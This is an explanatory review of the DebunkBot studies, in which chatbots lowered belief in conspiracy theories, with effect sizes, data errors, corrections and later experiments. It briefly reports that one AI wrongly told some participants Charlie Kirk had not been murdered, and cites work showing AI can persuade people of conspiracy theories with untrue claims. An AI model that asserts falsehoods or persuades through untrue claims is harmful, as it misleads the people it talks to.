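# The DebunkBot experiments: how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories

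## The 2024 experiments: design and results

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of a powerful and malevolent group, such as the claim that the CIA had John F. Kennedy killed or that NASA filmed the moon landings in a studio. By some estimates, as many as half of Americans believe at least one such theory. DebunkBot is an AI chatbot that argues against them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, published in Science in September 2024, describes the experiments behind it. They involved 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. A written conversation of about eight minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo lowered belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later.

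### The needs-based account and the authors' alternative

The prevailing view in psychology gave little reason to expect this, because it explained conspiracy belief mainly by the needs it meets for the believer. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017), in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, sorted the motives into three kinds: epistemic (wanting to understand events and be certain about them), existential (wanting to feel safe and in control) and social (wanting to think well of oneself and one's group). Some experiments support this view, finding, for example, that people endorse conspiracy theories more when they feel unable to control outcomes or after they have been ostracized.

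If a conspiracy theory meets a psychological need or ties the believer to a group they value, giving it up means a loss that no fact can make up for, so the believer has a motive to discount counterevidence. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) note a second common explanation for this resistance, which is that believers can treat any evidence against the plot as proof of a deeper conspiracy.

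The needs-based account also has gaps. Douglas and colleagues found little sign that conspiracy belief satisfies the needs that draw people to it, and in some experiments exposure to conspiracy theories lowered people's sense of control. Longer-term evidence is mixed. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, analysed four annual surveys of 55,269 New Zealanders. People with less sense of control, belonging, self-esteem and meaning in life tended to believe more in conspiracy theories. But within the same person over time, changes in these needs had only small links to changes in conspiracy belief, and one link went against the theory, with a rise in the sense of meaning preceding a rise in conspiracy belief. Even if a need leads someone to adopt a conspiracy theory, it may not stop them from dropping it when they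 see good evidence.

*The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* (O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 earlier studies and found that most interventions did not work. Ordinary counterarguments had small effects, with a Cohen's d between about 0.05 and 0.37. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings are. Some larger effects came from warning people before they encountered a conspiracy theory, but this is of little use with someone who already believes one. Stasielowicz's meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, pooled 273 effect sizes from 56 samples. Costello and colleagues quote its average effect as 0.16, on a scale close to Cohen's d.

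They proposed instead that the results were weak because the rebuttals had been too generic. Committed believers often know a great deal about their theory, much of it wrong, and two believers in the same theory may rely on quite different evidence. One participant in the 2024 experiments doubted the moon landings because they thought the Van Allen radiation belts would have killed the astronauts, while others pointed to the behaviour of the American flag in the footage. A standard article about the flag would not address the concern about radiation. David Rand, then a professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management, suggested to Walsh, in *MIT study*, that debunking may fail because "it's hard to marshal just the right set of facts". A large language model can draw on wide knowledge and fit its reply to what a particular person has written, so it offered a way to test the idea. Stasielowicz's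 data also give the idea some support. According to PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, scrutiny of a theory's specific dates and numbers worked better than general appeals to scepticism.

### Procedure

The researchers ran Study 1 in January 2024 with Americans from an online survey panel, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories from the Belief in Conspiracy Theories Inventory (BCTI). They then described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible (the "focal conspiracy") and, on the next page, the evidence that had led them to it.

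GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a one-sentence assertion with no hint that it was a conspiracy theory. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). Nearly every result below is a change in this belief rating.

Before analysing any conversations, the researchers started with the 1,055 people who had completed the opening questions and excluded those who had not named a genuine conspiracy theory (20.6%), those who rated their own theory below 50 (3.5%) and those whose theory the AI had summarised inaccurately (3.6%), leaving 72.2%. The experiment therefore concerns people who already leaned towards a theory, unlike much earlier work, which studied randomly chosen survey-takers.

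The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to a debunking dialogue and 40% to a control dialogue. In the debunking dialogue, they instructed the AI to "very effectively persuade" the user to stop believing the theory, using simple language and arguing from the participant's own reasoning. They did not tell it to make only accurate claims. The instructions included the theory and the participant's belief rating, and the participant's account of the evidence was the opening message. The model had no web access and relied on what it had learned in training.

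The researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI, although past work had typically found people less receptive to corrections labeled as coming from an AI. Each conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. The AI's replies often ran to hundreds of words, with headings and lists, so they read more like short briefings than casual chat.

The control dialogue had the same three-round format but was about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. In the pets version, the AI also argued with the participant. The three topics gave similar results, and the researchers pooled them. Afterwards everyone rated the focal conspiracy again, along with the 15 BCTI theories.

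Study 2, in February and March 2024, repeated the procedure, with a few changes, on 2,286 Americans. The researchers worried that the BCTI had suggested conspiracy theories to participants, so they left it out. They also defined "conspiracy theory" and asked whether participants found any such theory compelling, instead of asking which one they believed. They disabled pasting to stop participants from using another chatbot to write their answers, and added a question on how important the theory was to the participant's view of the world. This time 64.6% of participants qualified as believers.

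### Effects immediately after the conversation

These are the results as published in 2024. The researchers later found inconsistent screening and extraneous rows in the dataset, as Phelan reported for the publisher of Science in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*.

In both studies belief fell much further after a debunking dialogue than after a control dialogue. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

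| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall in belief compared with control, in points | 16.8 (13.8 to 19.7) | 12.3 (10.1 to 14.7) |
| Cohen's d | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Average fall after debunking dialogue | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Average fall after control dialogue | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The 20% reduction is the average fall in belief as a percentage of the starting rating, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. In Study 1, the debunking group started at about 84 on average, so a fall of 21.4%, or about 18 points, left the average near 66, still leaning towards belief. The closest measure of how many participants gave up the theory is the share who ended below 50, which in that study was 27.4% after a debunking dialogue and 2.4% after a control dialogue. Costello and colleagues describe these participants as having become uncertain, although a rating below 50 leans towards "false".

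Part of any such fall could be an artefact of how the researchers chose the sample. Ratings fluctuate, so a rule that admits only people at 50 or above will catch some when their belief is unusually high. Those people will tend to give a lower number when asked again, even if nothing has happened in between. This is called regression to the mean. The control group passed the same threshold and should drift down by the same amount, so subtracting its change removes the drift. The drift was small here, at 1.0% and 2.9%, which fits other evidence that conspiracy beliefs are fairly stable. Albath and colleagues cite a set of seven monthly surveys in which lasting differences between people accounted for about nine tenths of the variation.

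The selection rule also raises d, and a control group cannot correct for this. Costello and colleagues calculated d by dividing the difference between the two groups' average changes by the standard deviation of the ratings before the conversation, pooled across both groups. Only people who had scored between 50 and 100 were included, which narrowed the spread of ratings. A difference of 16.8 points and a d of 1.15 imply a standard deviation of about 15 points. A sample that included disbelievers might have a standard deviation of 30 points, in which case the same difference would give a d of 0.56. The d of 1.15 is correct as Costello and colleagues defined it, but the difference in points is easier to interpret. The d is also a poor basis for saying that the method is seven times as strong as the earlier average of 0.16, because many earlier studies did not select believers, and people who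 start high have more room to fall.

Writing out the case for a theory might itself distort the belief rating that follows. In Study 1, however, 303 participants had rated a BCTI item that closely matched their focal conspiracy before they wrote anything. On those items, the debunking dialogue still lowered belief by 12.0 points more than the control condition did. The researchers also report a weaker check, a replication with less attentive respondents from another panel, Lucid, in which belief fell by 11.0 points. That sample had only 101 people and no control group, so regression to the mean could account for some of the fall.

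### Durability

The researchers contacted Study 1 participants again after 10 days and after two months. Study 2 had no follow-up. Among treated participants, average belief at both dates was within one point of its level right after the conversation, and the confidence intervals allow for a rebound of about three points at most. Most of the interventions that O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed had been tested only for short-term effects.

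Dropout could have made the effect look more lasting than it was, because people who had returned to their old views might have been less willing to come back. As a pessimistic test, Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had all returned to their original ratings, and still found an effect of 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). The 14% seems inconsistent with their own account of the follow-ups, in which about 16% were missing at 10 days and about 32% at two months. But even if a third of the participants had reverted completely, a rough calculation suggests that about 10 points of the effect would remain. Those who dropped out of the debunking group had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much the conversation had changed the dropouts' beliefs.

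### Strongly held beliefs

The results are more mixed than the averages for people to whom a theory matters a great deal, the group about which the needs-based account makes its clearest prediction. The effect was smaller the more important participants said the theory was to their view of the world. Among those who gave the highest importance rating, it was 5.8 points, about half the Study 2 average, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero (0.3 to 11.4). Among participants in the top tenth for general conspiracy belief, who endorsed nearly all of the 15 BCTI theories, belief fell by 9.1 points more than in the control group.

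Belief in politically charged theories also fell, by 10.6 points for claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. The researchers sorted the focal conspiracy theories into 12 common types and found a significant reduction in all but one, with no significant difference between types. Belief fell more among participants who had more trust in AI or public institutions. A machine-learning analysis that looked for subgroups with unusual responses estimated reductions between 6.6 and 20.5 points, so no identifiable group appeared to be unaffected or to become more convinced.

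Personal commitment seems to weaken the effect without removing it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that believers cannot respond to facts, but it is compatible with a weaker claim, which Costello and colleagues accept, that needs and motives play some part in forming and maintaining these beliefs.

### Other beliefs and intended behaviour

Each conversation dealt with a single theory, but belief in others fell slightly too. In Study 1, average belief across the BCTI theories, excluding any that overlapped with the focal conspiracy, fell by 3.1 points in the debunking group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Many participants had never believed most of these theories, so their ratings could not fall much. Among theories that a participant had initially rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points in the debunking group and 3.3 points in the control group.

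The control group's ratings show regression to the mean. Its belief rose across all the theories but fell on those chosen for their high starting ratings. Subtracting that fall puts the effect of the dialogue on those theories at about 6 points rather than 9. A difference of 5.3 points remained after two months.

Study 2 measured what participants intended to do. After a debunking dialogue, they were 0.39 standard deviations more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted the focal conspiracy, and 0.42 standard deviations more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Their willingness to join a protest supporting the theory fell slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and few had wanted to protest to begin with.

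These are statements of intention. The researchers also tried to observe an actual choice by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant to sign it. But many of the petitions didn't oppose the theory. For example, one participant believed that the government was hiding aliens, and the petition called for more government transparency about aliens. When outside raters judged 404 of the petitions, a majority considered only 49.3% of them to oppose the theory, and the researchers dropped the measure.

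### True theories and the accuracy of the AI

Some conspiracies really happened, so an AI instructed to argue against whatever a person believes might talk people out of the truth. In Study 2, 1.2% of participants named a true theory, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. Their belief rose by an estimated 6.5 points, but this estimate is based on fewer than 20 people, and its confidence interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. The difference from the effect on other theories was statistically significant, but with so few cases it is weak evidence.

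Across all the theories, the dialogues seem to have worked best where the AI had the strongest case. GPT-4 Turbo had rated each theory for plausibility. For the least plausible, which made up 30.3% of the total, the debunking dialogue lowered belief by 16.3 points more than control. For the group rated slightly less plausible than the true theories, a mixture of true statements and innocuous conspiracies, the reduction was 5.5 points and not statistically significant.

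The researchers also hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims the AI made in example conversations covering the 11 major groups of theories. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false, and found no liberal or conservative bias. This is a small sample from thousands of conversations, and even a random sample of 128 claims with no false ones would be compatible with a little over 2% of the AI's claims being false. The result is still fairly good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo did not persuade people mainly by inventing facts, even though its instructions did not forbid this.

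## Errors in the published data and the limits of the design

In February 2026 the paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, the American Association for the Advancement of Science's annual award for the most outstanding paper in its journal, *Science*. Costello, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, told Bittel in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that the team had rechecked all the data because the effect was four to five times larger than they expected.

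The recheck missed faults in the public dataset that made it hard to reproduce some of the paper's figures. When the researchers later learned of them, they told Science, and in June 2026 the journal issued an expression of concern, a notice that a published paper has a possible problem still under review. Meagan Phelan, communications director of the Science journals, said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that the authors had come forward the month before.

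On 29 September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to their record in the public repository Dryad, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). *Science* does not appear to have published a final correction as of early December 2026, so the expression of concern still seems to be in force.

### The two faults

According to Phelan, the paper and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria differently, and an error in the merging code had added rows to the public dataset that did not belong there. The notice does not specify which criteria differed, and Costello declined to give Retraction Watch details while the journal was reviewing the reanalysis.

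The participant counts in the accepted manuscript by Costello and colleagues are inconsistent. The methods section lists 774 people in Study 1 and 1,553 in Study 2, a total of 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190. The gender breakdown for Study 2 adds up to only 1,407, possibly because of one exclusion rule. The researchers say they excluded people whose theory the AI had summarised inaccurately, but their step-by-step count for Study 2 never subtracts them. They also report that 90.6% of participants called the summary accurate, and 90.6% of 1,553 is 1,407. The match could be a coincidence, and the corrected sample is smaller still.

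Study 1 has a similar problem. Its dropout rates seem to be based on two different starting samples. The rate at 10 days implies a sample of about 748, the corrected number, while the rate at two months implies 774.

Because these screening rules rely on answers that participants gave before the conversation, they affect the debunking and control groups alike, and the comparison between the groups stays fair whichever version the researchers apply. The size of the estimate can still change, because the rules determine whose beliefs it describes. Including people who had named no real conspiracy theory, or whose theory the AI had misstated, would probably dilute the effect. The manuscript provides some evidence for this. When the researchers kept only the 1,696 participants whose statements passed all four of their AI checks for a conspiracy theory, the effect rose from 16.8 to 17.2 points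 in Study 1 and from 12.3 to 13.9 points in Study 2.

Extraneous rows are potentially more serious, because random assignment doesn't protect against them. A row could join one person's first rating to another person's second rating and so record a change of mind that nobody had. If such rows were unrelated to which conversation people received, they would mostly add noise and pull the difference between the groups towards zero. Duplicates of real participants would leave the difference roughly right but make the confidence interval too narrow. The bad rows would inflate the effect only if they showed unusually large falls in belief in the debunking group, or rises in the control group. The notice says that the rows were in the published dataset, but not whether the paper's own estimates included them.

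The number of records removed limits how much they could have distorted the results. If the correction only removed records, and all 26 removed from Study 1 were in the debunking group, each would have needed to show a fall of about 300 points on a 100-point scale to produce the whole published effect. For the 207 records removed from Study 2, the same calculation gives about 55 points each, which is theoretically possible, but only if nearly all of them were in one group and showed very large falls. This is a rough check that ignores any changes to the records that stayed in the sample, and it can't replace the corrected estimates.

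### The corrected figures

| | 2024 manuscript | Corrected data, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 sample | 774 | 748 |
| Study 2 sample | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Sum of the two | 2,327 | 2,094 |
| Total in the abstract | 2,190 | 2,044 |
| Fall in belief in the abstract | About 20% | About 20% |
| Effect still present after two months | Yes | Yes |

The corrected abstract counts only the 2,044 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The other 50 passed the screening but lacked complete ratings. Even if all 50 had been in the debunking group and had not changed their minds, including them would reduce the average effect by only about half a point. The new archive also has a file showing which attempt the researchers kept for people who entered a study more than once.

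The description of the archive does not give corrected values for the 16.8-point and 12.3-point figures. Costello and colleagues put the full results in a companion archive on Zenodo, another public repository, along with their code, a log of the corrections and replacement supplementary materials. The "about 20%" in the new abstract is rounded, so it is compatible with modest changes in either study.

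The 2024 manuscript also describes robust standard errors, which allow ratings to vary more in one group than in the other, but the original code used ordinary standard errors, which assume equal variation. The correction follows the code. The assumption of equal variation is doubtful here because the debunking dialogue changed some people's ratings a lot and others' hardly at all, while the control group's ratings barely changed. With effects this large, the choice is unlikely to affect whether the main results are statistically significant, but it could make the confidence intervals slightly too narrow or too wide.

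Costello told Retraction Watch that none of the findings or conclusions would change. The researchers had reported to Science that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Science was still evaluating their assessment when it issued the notice. The rounded figures in the new abstract are consistent with that assessment, and other researchers can now test it against the corrected data.

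### Independent checks

Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments. Because these experiments collected new data, they are better evidence that the effect is real than a reanalysis of the faulty dataset would be. But Retraction Watch does not give their sample sizes or effect sizes, so its coverage does not show whether 20% is the right figure.

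Nyhan also argued that journals should rerun a paper's analyses with the authors' data and code before accepting it. "It's not perfect but it could help to prevent a lot of problems," he said. Such a check would probably have exposed a dataset that did not reproduce the printed figures, but it would be less likely to catch an error present in both the data and the paper.

In an earlier study, *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) analysed data supplied by Costello on visitors to debunkbot.com, a public version of the tool that the researchers had launched to coincide with the paper. Despite its subtitle, "Replicating Costello, Rand, Pennycook (2024)", the study did not check the data from the original experiments. Visitors went through much the same steps as the debunking group in those experiments. Afterwards, 61% were less certain of their theory, 17% were more certain and 23% had not changed.

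These results point the same way as the experiments, but they are much weaker evidence. There was no control group, so some of the changes in both directions could be ordinary fluctuation. Dollman also included people who had started below 50, and 6% of participants rated their theory at 0 both times, so the AI had no belief to reduce. Another 3% stayed at exactly 50, where the slider was set at the start, so some of them may have just clicked through. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to start at 100 and stay there. Dollman suspected that some visitors were trolling.

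### Limits of the sample

Even with the data corrected, the results describe only people who were willing and able to sit at a computer and explain their beliefs in writing. All the participants were Americans who take online surveys for money, and the studies screened them further. In Study 1, 70 of the 1,190 people who began failed a test of whether they could write a coherent answer. In the first wave of Study 2, the researchers turned away 312 of 1,427 people for using a phone.

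Costello and colleagues acknowledge this limit and partly address it in their Lucid replication, which drew on people who take fewer academic surveys. Of the 901 people who entered, only 211 passed the attention checks, and 101 of those named a genuine conspiracy theory that they believed. The checks therefore removed most of the inattentive people the sample was meant to represent. Belief fell by 12.3 points among the 57 participants who started at 90 or above, but the replication had no control group, and regression to the mean could inflate this figure even more than it could the average for the whole sample.

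Later work by the same group filled part of this gap. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans from Lucid who endorsed claims of election fraud. The study included control conditions and again found a reduction in belief. The 2024 paper has no evidence from countries other than the United States and leaves that question to future research.

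The 2024 experiments also used a single AI model, and Costello and colleagues say other models might be more or less accurate or persuasive. DebunkBot has since moved to Google's Gemini, according to Bittel, so people who use it now are not talking to the model the researchers tested.

The experiments also leave a gap in the evidence about committed activists. Participants in Study 2 started out confident in their theories, with an average belief of about 81 out of 100, but the theories were only moderately important to their view of the world, with an average rating between 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 8.

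The researchers answer that belief fell even among people who gave their theory the highest importance rating, although by less. Their machine-learning analysis estimated a reduction of 4.5 to 17.7 points for this group, depending on people's other characteristics. But someone can give a theory the top rating in a survey without organising events around it or having friends who all believe it. Costello told Axios that the method is "not a miracle cure" (*Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024), and he and his colleagues accept that they do not know whether it would work on people active in conspiracy groups.

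The evidence that the effect lasts is also narrower than the abstract might suggest. Only Study 1 had follow-ups. The last was at two months, and 529 people answered it. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), reports that a later ADL-supported study also found a durable reduction. This makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to one sample.

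### Whether believers would choose to use it

The experiments paid people to talk to the AI. Outside a study, believers would have to seek out an AI designed to change their minds, and Costello and colleagues think few entrenched believers are likely to do so. This may be the most important limit on practical use, because even a large effect per conversation achieves little if believers never have one.

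The traffic to debunkbot.com gives some idea of who comes voluntarily. Dollman reports that the site had more than 30,000 visitors in its first few months, but that the vast majority never finished a conversation. Those who gave their details were mostly white and highly educated, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. About 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% Republican. Dollman describes this as the population least associated with conspiracy thinking. Many had probably read about the tool in the news and wanted to try it. The AI judged that 44% of visitors who entered at least 30 characters had not described a conspiracy theory.

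These figures may understate the interest among believers. About a third of visitors asked the researchers not to use their data, and Dollman points out that such a study would most want to include the people who are most suspicious of researchers. The site's invitation to "test your beliefs against an AI" might also have put some believers off or encouraged them to treat the conversation as a contest.

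To reach more people, Costello and colleagues suggest that search engines could answer conspiracy-related queries with accurate summaries that users can reply to, and that schools could use the dialogues to teach critical thinking. Costello told Bittel that some teachers have already used DebunkBot in class. The researchers also propose making the conversations anonymous and publishing the instructions given to the AI, which might reassure people who distrust it.

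Another of their proposals would not require believers to seek out the tool. AI accounts on social media could reply to people who post conspiracy theories, and other readers would see the correction too. Rand said in The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026) that such bots were "coming soon to X and Facebook". But a public reply differs from the treatment in the 2024 experiments, in which participants had agreed to talk, set out their evidence in private and then read several long answers to it. Someone who receives an unrequested correction in front of their followers may be less willing to read it, and may have more to lose by conceding the point.

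## Later experiments: what changes minds, and for which beliefs

The 2024 experiments showed that the debunking dialogue as a whole lowers belief, but not which part of it causes the drop. Participants read a lot of evidence, but the replies were also long, polite and apparently neutral, and they came from a machine that many would have found novel. Later experiments tested these features separately and tried the method on other kinds of belief. Most of these studies share three authors, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, so the findings have less independent confirmation than the number of studies suggests.

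### Removing one ingredient at a time

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The first had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. One group had nearly the same dialogue as in the 2024 study, and each of seven other groups had a version with one feature changed.

| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief, in points (95% confidence interval) |
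|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Told the AI to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
| Told the AI to be as brief as it could, which halved its word count | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Kept the participant's evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
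| Took the first belief rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |
| Told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |

Only the last change, which stopped the AI from using facts or reasoning, clearly weakened the effect, reducing it by about two thirds. Of the participants who started above 50, 16.5% ended below 50 after the standard dialogue, compared with 5.7% after the dialogue without facts or reasoning.

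Two of the changes tested whether the result came from how the researchers measured belief. In the original procedure, the statement that participants rated often included their own evidence. Someone could therefore lower their rating because they had conceded a detail, such as the behaviour of the flag on the moon, while still believing that NASA faked the landings. But belief fell just as much when the statement left the evidence out. It also made little difference whether people gave their first rating before or after writing about their evidence.

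The second experiment had 903 participants and used the newer GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 points after a single message tailored to the participant's reasons, and 1.4 points after an unrelated conversation. Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message kept 79% of the full effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth may add something, but most of the effect occurs without it.

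These comparisons show which features the method can work without, but they are poor at detecting small contributions. In the first experiment, each could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard effect. Telling participants about the AI's aim, for example, could have reduced the effect by as much as 6 points or increased it by as much as 2.5. The researchers also removed features one at a time. If a friendly tone and an appearance of neutrality can each make up for the lack of the other, removing only one would not show that either matters.

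### What counts as "facts"

The instruction to persuade without facts forbade counterevidence, alternative explanations, critical thinking and any other appeal to reason, but required the AI to make clear that it considered the theory false. The AI used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking believers in 9/11 theories to think of the victims and first responders. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Because this version removed facts, sources and reasoning together, the experiment cannot show which of them mattered most.

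The brief version contained about a third fewer factual claims than the standard dialogue, yet belief fell at least as much. This is some evidence that the number of claims is not the key factor. Costello and colleagues suggest that the effect may depend on having the right counterevidence for a particular believer.

The researchers also had another AI model rate the persuasive strategies in each conversation. Belief fell more when the AI relied more on evidence and credible sources, but not when it did more to build rapport, tell stories or appeal to empathy. This is weaker evidence than the experimental comparison, because the AI may have offered more evidence against theories that were easier to refute. Participants' explanations fit the finding about evidence. Those whose views had shifted mostly credited the facts and logic, while those whose views had stayed the same often complained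 of bias or a lack of depth or evidence.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for conspiracy theories and found that claims do not have to be true to persuade.

### Are participants just being polite?

People in an experiment may guess what the researchers hope to find and adjust their answers to match, which psychologists call a demand effect. The control group in the 2024 experiments does not remove this problem, because someone who has spent eight minutes reading arguments against their theory can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, while someone who has been discussing cats and dogs probably can't.

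If demand effects explained the fall in belief, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds should have made the fall larger, but it was slightly smaller. The version without facts is a stronger test, because the AI made its purpose obvious by telling participants outright that their theory was false. Belief fell by only 3.8 points in that version.

The ADL-supported study of antisemitic theories included a group to test this objection. After an unrelated conversation, these participants read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that conspiracy theories are dangerous, with no counterarguments. The debunking dialogue lowered belief by 9.3 points more than this message did, and by 13.1 points more than an unrelated conversation alone. The message therefore accounts for about 4 of the 13.1 points, close to the figure for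 the version without facts.

So the wish to please probably explains less than half of the effect. Some doubt remains, because people may feel more pressure to concede after a detailed argument than after a bare assertion. The follow-ups reduce that doubt, since participants are unlikely to keep up a polite answer for a month or two.

The objection is stronger where effects are small. In the second experiment of *Dialogues on Democracy*, the study of Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud, one group talked to an AI that contradicted them without giving reasons. In the preregistered sample, contradiction produced a 3.3-point drop in belief that fraud had changed the 2020 result, compared with an unrelated chat. An evidence-based dialogue produced a similar drop of 2.8 points. But contradiction had no effect on participants' certainty about the more specific claims they had written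 themselves, while evidence lowered it by 3.1 points.

### Rapport and the identity of the AI

Rapport seems to matter little. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told to inform or to be brief did much less to validate participants or find common ground, and the effect did not shrink noticeably. Rand described some unpublished experiments to The Wall Street Journal in which the AI was affirming, neutral or condescending. The affirming and neutral versions worked equally well. Condescension made the AI somewhat less effective, but only when people knew they were talking to an AI. When people were told it was a human expert, condescension made them less interested in talking to the expert but did not reduce the effect. Rand gave no sample sizes or effect sizes, so these results are hard to weigh.

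The conversations might also work because people see AI as objective and defer to it. Boissin and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers from the 2024 paper, tested this with 955 participants by telling some that they were talking to a human expert. According to *Just the Facts*, belief fell by a comparable amount in both groups.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), an independent experiment with 554 people, found that a chatbot reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories less when it was labeled as an AI. Belief fell by 12.9 points among those who thought they were talking to a human and by 7.1 points among those who knew it was an AI, and rose by 0.8 points in the control group. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for nearly two thirds of the difference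 between the labels.

The study is also one of the few independent confirmations of the basic effect. The openly labelled AI reduced belief by 7.9 points compared with the control. However, the researchers defined conspiracy theories loosely enough to include the claim that the virus came from a laboratory, which is still in dispute. The AI therefore had a weaker case against some participants than it would have had against people who believe the moon landing was faked.

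The two labelling experiments gave different results on whether people resist an AI, but neither supports the idea that the method works because people defer to one. Trust still makes some difference. When Costello and colleagues pooled their second experiment with the two from 2024, the effect grew by about 2 points for each step on a seven-point scale of trust in AI, though it was still 10.7 points among people with low trust. An AI can also lose some influence if people think it is partisan. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, participants in the stronger version of the treatment were less likely to call the model persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations.

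The novelty of chatbots is also unlikely to explain the effect. The experiment with GPT-5.2 took place about two years after the first 2024 experiment. Chatbots were much more familiar by then, but the dialogue still lowered belief by 13.1 points more than the control condition did, which is close to the published figure for the second 2024 experiment.

### Other kinds of belief

Many of the theories in the 2024 experiments were old, and people had already debunked them at length. Later studies tested beliefs that seem harder to change, either because they involve prejudice or party loyalty or because little is yet known about the event. The table compares each debunking dialogue with an unrelated conversation. The three researchers who wrote the 2024 paper also co-wrote all of these studies.

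| Belief | Participants | Model | Extra fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 |
| Theories about the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life | 472 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 |
| Theories about the killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 | 1,042 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 |
| Fraud in the 2020 election (second experiment) | 598 | GPT-4 Turbo | 4.4 |

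**Antisemitic theories.** The researchers recruited people who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as that Jewish families manipulate world events. The effect was about as large as in the 2024 experiments, but smaller among the quarter of participants who most strongly endorsed antisemitic theories in general. Participants' reasons for their beliefs varied widely. For example, 60% of the claims they made in support of the "Great Replacement" theory came from only one person each. This supports the original argument that a standard rebuttal will miss much of what believers think.

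About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered a follow-up survey. Average belief in the debunking group had fallen from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then risen to 70.3 by the follow-up, so about four fifths of the drop remained. The researchers estimate that less of the effect lasted, 49%, and attribute the lower figure largely to belief also drifting down in the control group. The effect was less durable than in the 2024 result, where belief hardly rebounded.

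The dialogue did not make participants as a whole feel more favourable towards Jews. Among the 266 who started out unfavourable, ratings rose 7.3 points more than in the control group, but the difference between the conditions in this subgroup was not significant at the follow-up.

**Unfolding events.** For *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) began experiments within about a week of each attack. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the man who shot at Trump, which should have made persuasion harder for an AI that depends on evidence. The AI relied less on facts and reasoning than in dialogues about older theories, and more on the argument that people should not draw conclusions while so little is known. After Kirk's death, more was known, and the AI's approach was closer to its usual one.

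The effects were roughly half as large as for antisemitic theories. This would make sense if the dialogues persuade people largely through evidence, although the samples and models also differed. The dialogues still reduced belief, which suggests that pointing out how weak the case for a theory is can help even when there is little evidence against it. The researchers also suggest that new beliefs may not have had time to become firmly held.

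A third group in each experiment read a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the event. The dialogue lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk experiment, which implies that the list lowered belief by only about 1 point. Facts are evidently not enough if they do not address what the person believes. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, seven of them with eligible believers, the AI wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations did not substantially change the immediate results.

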